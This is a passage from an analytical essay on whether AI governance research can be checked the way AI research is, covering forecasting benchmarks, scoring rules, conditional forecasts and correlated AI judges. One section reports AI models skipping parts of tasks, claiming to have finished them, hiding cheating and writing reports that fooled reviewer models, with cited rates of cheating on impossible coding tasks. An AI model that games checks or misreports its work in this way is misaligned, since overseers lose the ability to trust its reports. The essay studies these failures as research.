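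This history weakens the idea that AI research is checkable by nature, since a funder with money and authority made parts of it checkable. But it also gives some support to the view that AI research will pull ahead. Koch and Peterson conclude that the field made its most dramatic progress after it adopted narrow scores, and largely because of them. Researchers could make very fast progress without measuring the true value of an idea.

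### What the same money would buy in governance

A foundation or a ministry could try to repeat what DARPA did. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) lists the main elements of DARPA's scheme: public training data with the right answers, competitors working on the same task, and a referee that scores their entries.

One suitable task would be finding loopholes in draft rules. Lawyers could write or adapt several hundred regulations, each with a known gap, and a program could check whether an agent had found it. This would be affordable. The initial screening for SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 reviews. The same number of one-hour reviews by lawyers charging $300 an hour would cost about $1.5 million.

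The result would probably have the same faults as the coding benchmarks. An agent that found a real loophole the lawyers had overlooked would be marked wrong, like a programmer who gave a function a different name from the one the tests expected. If the organisers used real rules that a regulator had later amended, models might remember the amendment. These faults would also be harder to fix, because engineers who disagree about a test can run the code, but lawyers who disagree about a clause may have to wait for a court to rule.

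A score of this kind would also influence what people study. If funders paid for success at finding loopholes, researchers would do more of that and less work on whether a rule should exist. DARPA could choose the task because it was buying a product it wanted, but a government that chose the score for AI policy research would be deciding which policy goals counted. Qualities that are hard to score, such as fairness to people who had no part in drafting the rule, could be neglected, as explainability was in AI research.

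The money would therefore pay for checks on some parts of governance research and perhaps speed those parts up considerably. DARPA's competition worked because a recording has a correct transcript that a person can type out in advance. A larger budget would not produce the same kind of score for a new law's effects, because nobody can say beforehand what they will be.

### How much of the gap is left

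Those who expect AI research to pull ahead can accept all the evidence about faulty benchmarks and still argue that an imperfect score is useful when experiments are quick to run. The automated alignment researchers needed about half an hour on one chip to test a method, so a hundred chips could run 4,800 tests a day at that rate. Researchers can then test the best methods on other benchmarks, although this will not reveal a fault that all the benchmarks share.

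The audits also count partly in favour of AI research, because they show that faults in its checks can be found. OpenAI took about 18 months to discover how bad SWE-bench Verified was, but it could then examine individual tests and identify their faults. In the second audit, agents did much of the inspection. They found fewer broken tasks than the engineers did, and where they named a type of fault, the engineers' judgements matched in 74% of cases. Better agents should make such repairs easier.

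New models also eventually face a test in use. A model that does well on coding benchmarks but badly in real projects will disappoint its customers within months. This feedback comes much faster than it does for most laws, but it applies to the whole model, so developers may struggle to tell which of a hundred changes helped. Users can also reward the wrong thing. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* cites ChatGPT's sycophancy as an example of a model that had improved on the wrong measure.

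The slow parts of AI research still limit how far cheap experiments can speed up the whole. Suppose agents make some of the work ten times faster and leave the rest, such as choosing what to study, at its old pace. If *s* is the share of the work that stays slow, the overall speed-up is 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/10):

| Share of the work that stays slow | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 times |
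| 10% | 5.3 times |
| 30% | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 60% | 1.6 times |

If 60% of governance research stayed slow and none of AI research did, AI research would speed up more than six times as much as governance research. If 30% of AI research also stayed slow, the ratio would fall to about 1.7, and at 50% there would be hardly any gap. These shares are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much consists of raising well-defined scores. If most of it is raising scores, their agents' failures matter little to the pace of AI progress. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before would be consistent with a large share of AI research staying slow, but a shortage of chips could also explain it.

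The slow share is also likely to fall faster in AI research than in governance. Companies have strong reasons to train agents in research taste, and each finished project gives them a result to train on, even if it arrives late. Paleka expects companies to put this training ahead of almost everything else, so for a year or two the models they sell would be underdeveloped for other work. Governance researchers would be using those models, and few of their own projects would have produced a result to train on.

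## Whether real events can serve as the check

Governance researchers can compare predictions recorded in advance with real events, without waiting for their own projects to finish. Parliaments vote on bills every week, regulators publish rules, and governments sign or abandon agreements. If these events could check policy work as test suites check code, developers could train agents on them, and governance research would be less likely to lag.

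The four views first differ on how far real events can serve as a check on governance research. Those who think much of this research is checkable can point to AI systems that now rival the best human forecasters. Those who think it lacks checks or data can answer that events show only what followed from the choice a government made, not what would have followed from another.

### Which questions events settle

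Suppose a parliament is debating a bill that would make AI developers report serious incidents. Researchers could ask at least five questions about it:

| Question | When events answer it |
|---|---|
| Will parliament pass the bill by 30 June? | By 30 June |
| Will at least five developers file a report in the law's first year? | A year after the law starts |
| Will an AI accident kill 100 or more people before 2040? | In 2040, or sooner if one happens |
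| Did the law prevent any accidents? | Never directly |
| Was the law worth what it cost developers? | Never |

The third question has a ground truth, but it may arrive too late to guide the vote or to train a model that its developer will soon replace. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI forecaster whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within five minutes, the system put the chance at 7%. Nobody can score that answer until 2040, and perhaps not even then, because the country does not routinely count colds.

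The fourth question is about a counterfactual, which nobody can observe. The fifth depends on the answer to the fourth and on how much a government values safety.

Forecasters usually give probabilities, and researchers often grade them with the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of the event is *q*, a forecast of *p* will on average score

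*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't change the second term, so the best strategy is to set *p* equal to *q*, which means reporting an honest estimate. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper". *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason* (2026) notes that forecasting researchers have long used proper rules.

A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance and sees it happen gets a poor score of 0.64, even though events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. A useful check therefore needs many questions.

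### Testing agents on past events

The quickest way to get many scores is to use questions whose outcomes are already known. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind from FutureSearch, a forecasting company. It has 1,417 questions about events between October and December 2025. About 23% concern regulatory and policy actions, and another 13% American government and public policy. For each question, the company saved an average of about 10,100 web pages from the time the question was asked. The agents can search only those pages, so they can't look up the outcome.

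An agent needs five or six minutes for a question. The most expensive one cost $0.55 each time, so a run through the whole set costs about $780. Judged by speed and scale, which are two of Wei's five conditions, these questions are not much harder to check than coding problems. The average Brier scores were:

- Claude Opus 4.6: 0.131
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.143
- GPT-5.4: 0.151
- Grok 4.20 Beta: 0.165, on 1,300 of the questions

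Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The paper's breakdown of the scores implies that always giving the overall frequency of "yes" would score about 0.20, so all four agents' forecasts reflected some information about the individual questions. Liptay and colleagues also built a stronger forecaster, using methods such as averaging several runs and correcting for past bias. On 1,367 of the questions, it scored 0.119 and Opus scored 0.130, though they acknowledge they may have fitted it too closely to this set.

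Small differences like these show up only in large samples. Opus led Gemini by 0.012, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.021. With 14 questions, the interval would be about ten times as wide, too wide to tell which agent was better. A ministry that tested its agents only on its own dozen AI laws would have the same problem.

Expert forecasters then read the 130 Opus forecasts that were furthest from the outcome or furthest behind the stronger forecaster, and found significant strategic errors in 24. In one case, Brazil's lower house had repeatedly scheduled a vote on a recycling and waste bill without holding it, and Opus gave the bill a 30% chance of passing by the end of the year. Opus did not account for the United Nations climate summit that Brazil was about to host, where the country would want an achievement to present. The stronger forecaster did, and gave 70%. The house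 passed the bill 12 days before the summit. In another case, Opus took a Nigerian lecturers' union's threat of an indefinite strike at face value, although the union was also making progress in negotiations, and no such strike followed.

Governance researchers have the same difficulty predicting whether a rival government will carry out a threat. The archive lets developers find such mistakes and try a fix the same day. But the reviewers did not examine Opus's good forecasts, some of which may have been correct despite faulty reasoning.

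*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) reports a similar test with 287 questions in nine fields, including politics and geopolitics. On about a quarter of them, agents built on eight leading models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%. Even a good forecaster can get a result like this. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives every event a 75% chance will also do worse than the constant forecast on a quarter of the questions, because a quarter of the events won't happen.

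Leakage is a more serious problem for these tests. Liptay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after the questions' starting date. FutureSearch warns of the same advantage on its public leaderboard, where the models' training data ends at dates from June 2025 to May 2026. Developers therefore have to keep writing new questions. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes the successor to the 2025 set, which has 1,907 resolved questions, 392 of them with numerical answers.

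New questions keep the answers out of a model's training data, but they are hard to use for slow outcomes. If the training data ends in January and the developer tests the model in October, the test can cover forecasts of at most nine months. Researchers can check whether the model predicts which bills will pass this session, but not whether it predicts a law's effects over four years. To check that, they have to use an older model or wait for the results.

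### A benchmark made from AI policies

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) chose an old model for *GPS-BENCH*. They collected the full text of 1,233 policy instruments, such as bills, laws and regulations on AI. Human annotators labelled 679 cases and cited evidence for their labels. A language model labelled another 4,235 records, which the researchers used for training but not for their main tests. All the training cases date from before 2024, and the test cases date from 2024 or later.

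Le and colleagues score predictions of three things:

- **Passage:** whether a government or legislature adopts the measure.
- **Relevance:** which of 34 kinds of actor, such as chipmakers or regulators, it materially affects.
- **Impact:** whether each affected actor gains or loses.

They score predictions of passage by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of adopted measures and the share of failed measures that a model identifies correctly. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because most bills fail. Of the 558 AI bills they found in recent sessions of the US Congress, 14 had become law, so a program that always answered "no" would score about 97% on ordinary accuracy but 50% on balanced accuracy, the same as guessing.

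F1 scores measure performance on relevance and impact. They combine precision (*P*, how many of the model's positive answers are right) and recall (*R*, how many of the true cases it finds) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The impact score is a macro-F1, the average of the F1 for gains and the F1 for losses, so a model can't score well by ignoring the rarer answer.

| Target | What the model had | Score |
|---|---|---|
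| Passage | The jurisdiction only | 0.86 |
| Passage | The bill | 0.80 |
| Passage | The bill and the events before it | 0.89 |
| Impact | A small model with no extra training | 0.604 |
| Impact | The same model, trained on machine-labelled records | 0.630 |
| Impact | The same model, trained on human-labelled cases | 0.673 |
| Impact | The same model, trained on both | 0.716 |

In predicting whether a measure would pass, a crude rule based only on the measure's jurisdiction did better than a language model that read about the bill. When the model also received information about earlier events, such as a scandal that prompted the measure, it scored three points higher than the rule. Much of what looks like political foresight in these scores may therefore be knowledge that some jurisdictions adopt most of the measures in the collection and others adopt few.

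A harder test supports this reading. On 329 US bills, two newer models that saw only the title scored 0.51 and 0.55, little better than guessing. Le and colleagues used titles because the summaries in their collection revealed the outcome of most US bills. For the main test, they had removed telltale words such as "vetoed" from the summaries, but some hints may have remained and raised the scores in that test too.

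The main model used to predict passage was a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ended in September 2021, more than two years before the first test case, so its scores are a poor guide to what current agents could do. Even this model had some leakage. When Le and colleagues tested it on six facts about outcomes from 2023 or later, it produced four. Some may have been easy to guess, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all six, so a high score from a newer model could come mostly from memory.

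Recent measures are less likely to be in a model's training data, but nearly all of those with known outcomes are successes. An adoption is visible on the day it happens, while a bill counts as failed only when its legislature adjourns, which can take up to two years. Le and colleagues found only three failures that were free of leakage: a state bill that the governor vetoed and two international measures that their sponsors withdrew. A mistake on one of them would change balanced accuracy by about 17 points, so they left this test out of their main results. They have instead recorded predictions for 68 pending measures, which they plan to score after Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027.

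The impact results look more encouraging for training. The small model has about 7 billion parameters, and its longest training run took about 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. After training, it scored 0.62 for relevance, compared with 0.39 for an untrained GPT-3.5. However, the trained model seems to have chosen from 12 broad roles instead of 34, which would be easier.

Answers about a policy's impact are scored against a person's reading of the evidence. In the record for the US CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories, Intel counts as a loser because the government converted Intel's grants into a stake of about 10% in the company. Another annotator could reasonably count the billions of dollars in public money as a gain. A model trained on such labels learns what informed readers think of a policy, which is useful but is still expert opinion.

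Le and colleagues also tried giving each affected party its own agent. On a separate set of cases, one model that considered all the parties together scored 0.77 on impact, while separate agents scored 0.65, or 0.70 after three rounds of messages. In a simulation of the 2022 chip controls, agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese parties. When the researchers told the agents to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions did. No historical record shows which set of coalitions is more realistic.

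### Forecasting events that have not happened yet

There is no leakage if the model answers before the outcome exists. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, ran a business strategy contest this way. They picked 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training data ended. Models and people read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted which projects would raise the most. The researchers published the predictions before any outcome was known.

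Each language model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects. The main score was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual orders, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.74, the best investor 0.45, the managers as a group 0.19 and the worst investor 0.04. Gemini put 79% of pairs in the right order and the best investor 67%, though the paper elsewhere gives about 60% for that investor.

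With only 30 projects, Gemini's lead over the best investor falls just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.063). On another measure, the managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the best investor's raised 50%. In a second contest with 26 new projects and no human participants, the models scored slightly lower, and their ranking was moderately similar to that in the first.

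Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that Kickstarter gives quick, public results but leaves out competitors and regulators who react to what a company does. The contest shows that models can judge unfamiliar proposals without having seen the outcomes, but it does not test them on the reactions that make AI governance difficult.

Political forecasting contests come closer. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, found that AI systems had probably reached parity with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds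 of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

At least one of the questions was about AI governance, namely whether an American state or a European Union country would restrict the building of data centres. Others were about a hantavirus outbreak and the price of oil, according to Delo's Slovene report *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*.

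Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, is more cautious about these results. Parity on ForecastBench means that the difference between AI and people was too small to detect, and the article compares tournament wins to exhibition matches. Even so, the forecaster has dropped the view, written a year earlier, that AI could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

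The companies behind these systems use both kinds of test. They give an agent snapshots of old data and change its instructions to see whether its forecasts improve, then enter it in live contests. They also have customers in policy. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British start-up, supplies a large American company with scenarios for how its industry might be regulated and has worked for the British government.

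These results are strong evidence that at least some governance research can be checked. Predicting what legislatures and rival governments will do is part of the work, and agents now do it about as well as the best people, at least over a few months. Longer forecasts are harder for everyone. In a 2015 study, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were about as reliable as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Many laws take longer than 300 days just to come into force.

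### Forecasts that depend on a decision

A minister who is deciding whether to support the incident-reporting bill wants to know what would happen with the law and without it. Researchers can ask two agents for the chance of a serious AI accident within two years in each case:

| | If parliament passes the law | If parliament rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30% | 40% |
| Agent B | 30% | 20% |

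Agent A's forecasts suggest that the law would make accidents less likely, and agent B's suggest the opposite. If parliament passes the law, researchers can score only the forecasts of what would happen if it passed, and the agents agree on those. The two therefore get identical scores, although they would have given the minister opposite advice. The same problem arises whenever an organisation learns only from the results of the option it chose.

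With enough similar bills, some would pass and others would fail, so researchers could score both columns. But a second problem would remain, because parliaments don't pass laws at random. Suppose AI is equally likely to be in a dangerous period or a calm one, and parliament is more willing to act when it sees danger:

| | Dangerous period | Calm period |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that parliament passes the law | 80% | 20% |
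| Chance of an accident without the law | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of an accident with the law | 45% | 15% |

The law cuts the risk by a quarter in both periods. If parliament decided by tossing a coin, accidents would follow 30% of the time with the law and 40% without it, so agent A is right about the law's effect. But parliament passes most of these laws in dangerous periods, so accidents follow 39% of the time when it passes one (0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 15%) and 28% of the time when it doesn't (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20%).

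An agent that forecast 39% and 28% would get the best average Brier score, but the minister would conclude from its figures that the law causes accidents. Agent A would score worse. Training on these scores would therefore reinforce a misleading answer, however many laws the scores covered.

Researchers could reduce the problem by asking separately about dangerous and calm periods. That works only if they can tell the periods apart using the same information parliament had, which may have included secret briefings.

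Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* makes the same distinction between conditional forecasts of what tends to follow a decision and causal forecasts of what the decision would bring about. AI systems may have trouble even with conditional forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the essay, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is preparing a new benchmark, and experts there expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the best people. Liptay and colleagues left conditional questions for later work, describing them as much harder and possibly more useful for strategic decisions.

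### Ways to observe an effect

A natural experiment can sometimes separate a policy's effect from the reasons for adopting it. Suppose several states pass the reporting law, and a court strikes it down in one of them because of a drafting error. If accidents rise from 10 to 12 a year in a typical state that keeps the law, and from 10 to 15 in the state that loses it, the law appears to prevent about three accidents a year. This assumes that accidents would have risen equally in both places if the court had not struck down the law. An agent could predict the result of such a study before anyone ran it, and the study would then test the prediction.

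Le and colleagues plan to score policy predictions against observed outcomes first, then official inquiries, then credible estimates of cause and effect, then the judgment of independent experts. They expect to need experts when people dispute what caused an outcome or when the question is about a remedy nobody tried.

An earlier version of the project used a language model to identify what had gone wrong in 11 governance failures that official inquiries had examined. The model's answer matched the inquiry's in eight. Several of these cases were famous, including the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, so the model's training data may have included the findings. An inquiry's conclusion is also a judgement about causes, though a better-informed one than most.

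AI is poorly suited to natural experiments because the same model is often sold everywhere. If developers respond to one state's law by changing their product worldwide, accidents will fall in other states too, and comparing the states will make the law look useless.

A government can create its own comparison by running a pilot scheme. For example, a regulator could require 100 companies to report incidents for a year, then compare them with similar companies that had no such duty. The pilot could show how much reporting costs and whether companies file useful reports, but it would show much less about rare disasters. If one company in 1,000 has a serious accident each year, there is only about a 10% chance that any of the 100 will have one during the pilot, so a year without accidents would not show that the scheme worked. If companies volunteer for the pilot, they may also be more careful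 than the rest.

Deciding at random whether to adopt a policy would remove the bias that misled the minister. If a lottery decides which companies a regulator inspects, the inspected companies won't be systematically more dangerous than the others, and a conditional forecast about them will also be a forecast of the inspections' effect. A licensing agency that makes 400 similar decisions a year could settle 20 borderline cases by lottery and score its agents on those alone.

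Lotteries need many cases, however. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the yearly accident rate from 20% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, a regulator would need about 900 companies in each group. That may be possible for businesses that use AI, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. Companies might also object in court to a rule that binds them and spares a competitor by chance. And a treaty among all the leading AI powers leaves no comparable countries outside it, so researchers would still have to estimate its effect from theory and weaker comparisons.

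## Whether skill carries over to questions nobody can check

If every leading AI power signed a treaty, nobody could later check what would have happened without it. An agent could still give good advice about the treaty if it had learned sound judgement from questions whose answers can be checked, as a lawyer who has studied decided cases can advise on a new one. The second point on which the four views differ is whether judgement carries over in this way. The lack of a check would also matter less if readers could recognise good advice that they could not have written themselves.

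### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- **Raising a number.** Researchers have a clear measure, such as a model's error in predicting text, and ask whether it improved.
- **Normal science.** There is no single score, but experiments or mathematical proofs can show that an idea is wrong. Carlsmith puts biology, physics and parts of AI research here.
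- **Conceptual research.** Neither experiments nor proofs are available when someone has to judge the work, so people can only think and argue about it. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

The categories depend on how people check the work, not on the kind of thinking behind it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test it. A forecast about the 2040s is conceptual research even though it has a correct answer, because nobody will learn the answer in time to use it.

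Carlsmith writes about alignment research, but governance research includes the same three kinds of work. An agent that looks for loopholes in a set of test regulations is trying to raise a number. Engineers who hide altered chips in a shipment to see whether inspectors find them are doing normal science. Choosing between a treaty and a national licensing scheme is mostly conceptual work.

Carlsmith thinks people are much worse at evaluating conceptual research than normal science, since disagreements in philosophy and politics are widespread and hard to resolve. But he doesn't conclude that AI will be bad at doing conceptual research. In 2025 he already considered leading models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and he notes that conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments.

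He hopes agents will automate the experimental part of alignment research first, and that people will then use those agents to find out when to trust AI on the conceptual part. For example, the agents could run experiments on debate, in which one AI argues for the correct answer to a question and another for a wrong one. Researchers can count how often a judge who doesn't know the subject picks the right side. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce those results.

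Other experiments would measure transfer directly. Suppose researchers can grade easy and medium physics problems but not hard ones. They can train a model on the easy problems, measure how much it improves on the medium ones, and use the result to predict how it will do on the hard ones.

Governance researchers would benefit from this work too, because a ministry needs to know when to trust a model's judgement. But Carlsmith admits that such experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy and politics, where there are fewer agreed answers. He suggests, among other things, simulating a whole society and testing policies on it. Reed's objection to simulators applies here, since nobody could tell whether success in the simulation meant success outside it.

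Carlsmith also suggests planting mistakes in arguments, which is more practical. An experimenter could add a false causal claim to a policy memo and see whether readers find it with an AI system's help. This would measure how well readers find the kinds of mistakes experimenters can think of, which may not be the ones that matter most.

### Careless work on tasks that are hard to check

Bad habits can carry over along with skills. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that when he gave Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult tasks, they often left out parts of the work and reported that they had finished. They played down problems, and on very hard tasks they quite often cheated without making that clear. He saw this less on ordinary programming and most on work that a program can't easily check. The models seemed to him to be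 barely trying on conceptual and writing tasks.

In one small research project, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published result about language models and run further tests. It often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its report. But when he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically answered immediately that it had not.

Using a second copy of the model as a reviewer helped only partly. Some write-ups convinced the reviewer that the work had succeeded when it had not, occasionally even after Greenblatt had told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated could look better to the reviewer than honest runs that had achieved more.

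Greenblatt thinks models put too little effort into hard-to-check tasks mainly because developers' grading of those tasks rewards work that looks complete. If he is right, the models may have more skill than they use, and better grading could bring it out. But governance questions lack such grading. Greenblatt expects the lack of effort to hold back AI safety more than AI capabilities, especially if safety includes large questions of strategy.

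These observations come mostly from Greenblatt's own use of two models, although he also drew on what others had told him. He says he gives agents unusually hard tasks and leaves them working alone for long periods, which makes the problems more common. Opus 4.6 was already better than 4.5 at finishing its work, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. Company tests cited by Bowkis and colleagues are more systematic and show similar behaviour, but they cover only programming. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples.

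Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems would be much smaller within a year on tasks like his, and a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear. But he thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and a program can't check the work. Much governance research fits that description.

### How errors can survive review

Greenblatt eventually noticed the failures he describes. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about errors that nobody notices. They consider a company that uses AI agents to help decide whether its next model is safe to release, and they assume that none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work. Their argument runs as follows:

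1. The company needs to estimate the probability that the new model is secretly pursuing goals of its own.
2. It can't measure this directly, because it can't safely give the model a chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply.
3. They then have to combine many results, some of which depend on the same assumptions.
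4. Both of these steps are fuzzy tasks on which people make systematic mistakes. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents' remaining errors will tend to be the ones people miss.
5. In most fields, later experiments or failures in use expose such errors. Here, the company might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.
6. The agents therefore have to do these tasks well the first time. This requires either transfer from tasks that people can check, or a way to help people judge the harder tasks.

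Human researchers also make undetected errors, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors to be harder to find. Agents may make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers won't know to look for them. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers may have to rush.

Models already do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, and this is a common argument for transfer. Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is easy to supervise. Readers can usually tell good prose from bad, so developers can train models directly on readers' judgements, and transfer isn't needed to explain why models write well. The same reply applies to the success of AI forecasters, since developers can score short-term forecasts once the events have happened.

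Readers can judge a policy memo's prose much better than its recommendation. An agent trained on their approval could therefore seem wiser when it has only learned to write more clearly.

Most of the argument carries over to governance. Researchers have to judge what the results of a pilot scheme with 100 companies imply about a national law, and combine those results with other evidence. But the fifth step applies only to some decisions. A parliament can amend a reporting rule that turns out badly, although it may take years to notice the problem. It can't undo the publication of a dangerous model's parameters, because people will already have copied them.

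### Why a hundred judges may be worth only two

A ministry that doesn't trust one judge's opinion of a memo could ask a hundred judges and average their scores. Suppose the error in each score has variance *s*². Part of the error, with variance *rs*², is common to all the judges, perhaps because they learned from the same textbooks. The rest, with variance (1 − *r*)*s*², is specific to each judge. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then *r*.

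Averaging *n* scores leaves the common part untouched and divides the variance of the rest by *n*. The variance of the average is therefore

*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

The table shows how much of a single judge's error variance remains:

| Correlation between errors | 4 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 28% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 55% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 85% | 82% | 80% |

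If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a hundred judges' scores removes only about half of the error variance, no more than averaging two judges with unrelated errors would. The large panel would also look far more reliable than it was, because the error the judges share doesn't make them disagree. A margin of error calculated from the spread of the hundred scores would be about ten times too small.

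Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine language models from seven developers. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each pair was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

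All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong about 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten AI judges that compared pairs of answers. Together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, and using models from different developers or changing the instructions did not eliminate their shared errors. In repeated samples of 100 pairs, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

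Neither study tested the models on judging policy advice, so the correlation there could be higher or lower. The answers Kohli counted as correct were the majority choices of ordinary readers, who often disagreed, so on some pairs the models may have been right and the majority wrong.

Averaging can still help when much of the error is specific to each judge. In tests of AI debate, Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, found that averaging over several AI critics improved the results considerably. Searching for the most damaging critic added little, except in one coding test. A trade lawyer and a chip engineer may be more useful to a ministry than 20 reviewers with the same background, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

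### Leike's ways around the problem

The case for optimism can hold even if models are not yet good at hard fuzzy tasks. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has long wanted to hand over as much alignment research as possible to AI, as he explained in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Yet he admits in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his team has made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. The team's best guess was that step-by-step reasoning did not help with the fuzzy tasks for which it had correct answers.

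Leike still thinks an automated alignment researcher is in sight, because people can measure progress in many areas of the work. For other areas, he suggests several substitutes for good judgement:

- Researchers could write a list of grading criteria and revise it whenever agents find a way to exploit it.
- Developers could train models on examples of researchers' choices.
- Agents could try many ideas, including poor ones, and filter the results afterwards.
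- Agents could repeat the most interesting experiments to see whether the results hold.

He adds that his colleagues spend very little of their time on decisions that depend on research taste. They would therefore get much more done if AI did all the engineering, even if people kept making those decisions.

Some of these substitutes would work in governance. A think tank could record which questions its senior staff choose to study, and why, and use the records to train an agent. But an agent can't filter treaty designs without a way to check which ones are good, which is what governance lacks, and it can't try the same treaty repeatedly. Governance researchers may also spend more of their time on judgement than engineers do, in which case automating the rest of their work would help them less.

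Pfau replied to Leike that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If one model, or a few similar ones, did most of the research, fewer mistakes would be found. Pfau also doubts that people can separate the fuzzy judgements and check them, because even an agent that writes code has to decide which results to plot and which look odd. In governance, an agent that summarises 200 responses to a public consultation has to decide which to mention, and an official who reads only the summary can't see what it left out.

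Leike agreed that shared errors are a concern. He expected people to keep reviewing the important results for some time, giving them a chance to correct such errors, and he thought most small judgements did not matter much. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) is more doubtful about AI's judgement. He thinks the hard part of alignment research is turning vague concerns into precise questions and choosing which to pursue, and in March 2026 he thought AI was unlikely to be able to replace people in this within 18 months.

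### Rubrics and expert graders

Leike's list of grading criteria is an example of a rubric. Experts write the criteria once, and an AI judge scores each output against them. Developers can then use the scores for training without asking an expert to read every attempt.

*Sci2Pol* (2025) applies a rubric to policy briefs that language models write from scientific papers. An AI judge reads the paper, a brief by an expert and the model's brief, and gives the model's brief up to five points for each of four qualities:

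- It covers the main findings, methods and context.
- Every claim comes from the paper or is common knowledge.
- It is concise, well organised and suitable for policymakers.
- Its recommendations are concrete and follow from the evidence.

The judge can score all four by reading the documents, and none depends on whether the recommendations would work. A clear, well-sourced brief with a harmful recommendation could get full marks. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes rubrics for AI policy documents, but these measure how a document divides its emphasis among competing priorities, not how good its proposals are.

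Adding a criterion for effectiveness would not be enough. Suppose a rubric gives up to 20 points each for sourcing, legal accuracy, coverage of affected groups, clarity and likely effectiveness, and an agent starts with 12 points on each. If training raises the first four scores to 18 but lowers effectiveness to 8, the total rises from 60 to 80. The agent would be more useful for some purposes, because officials need accurate and well-sourced documents, but its advice would be worse.

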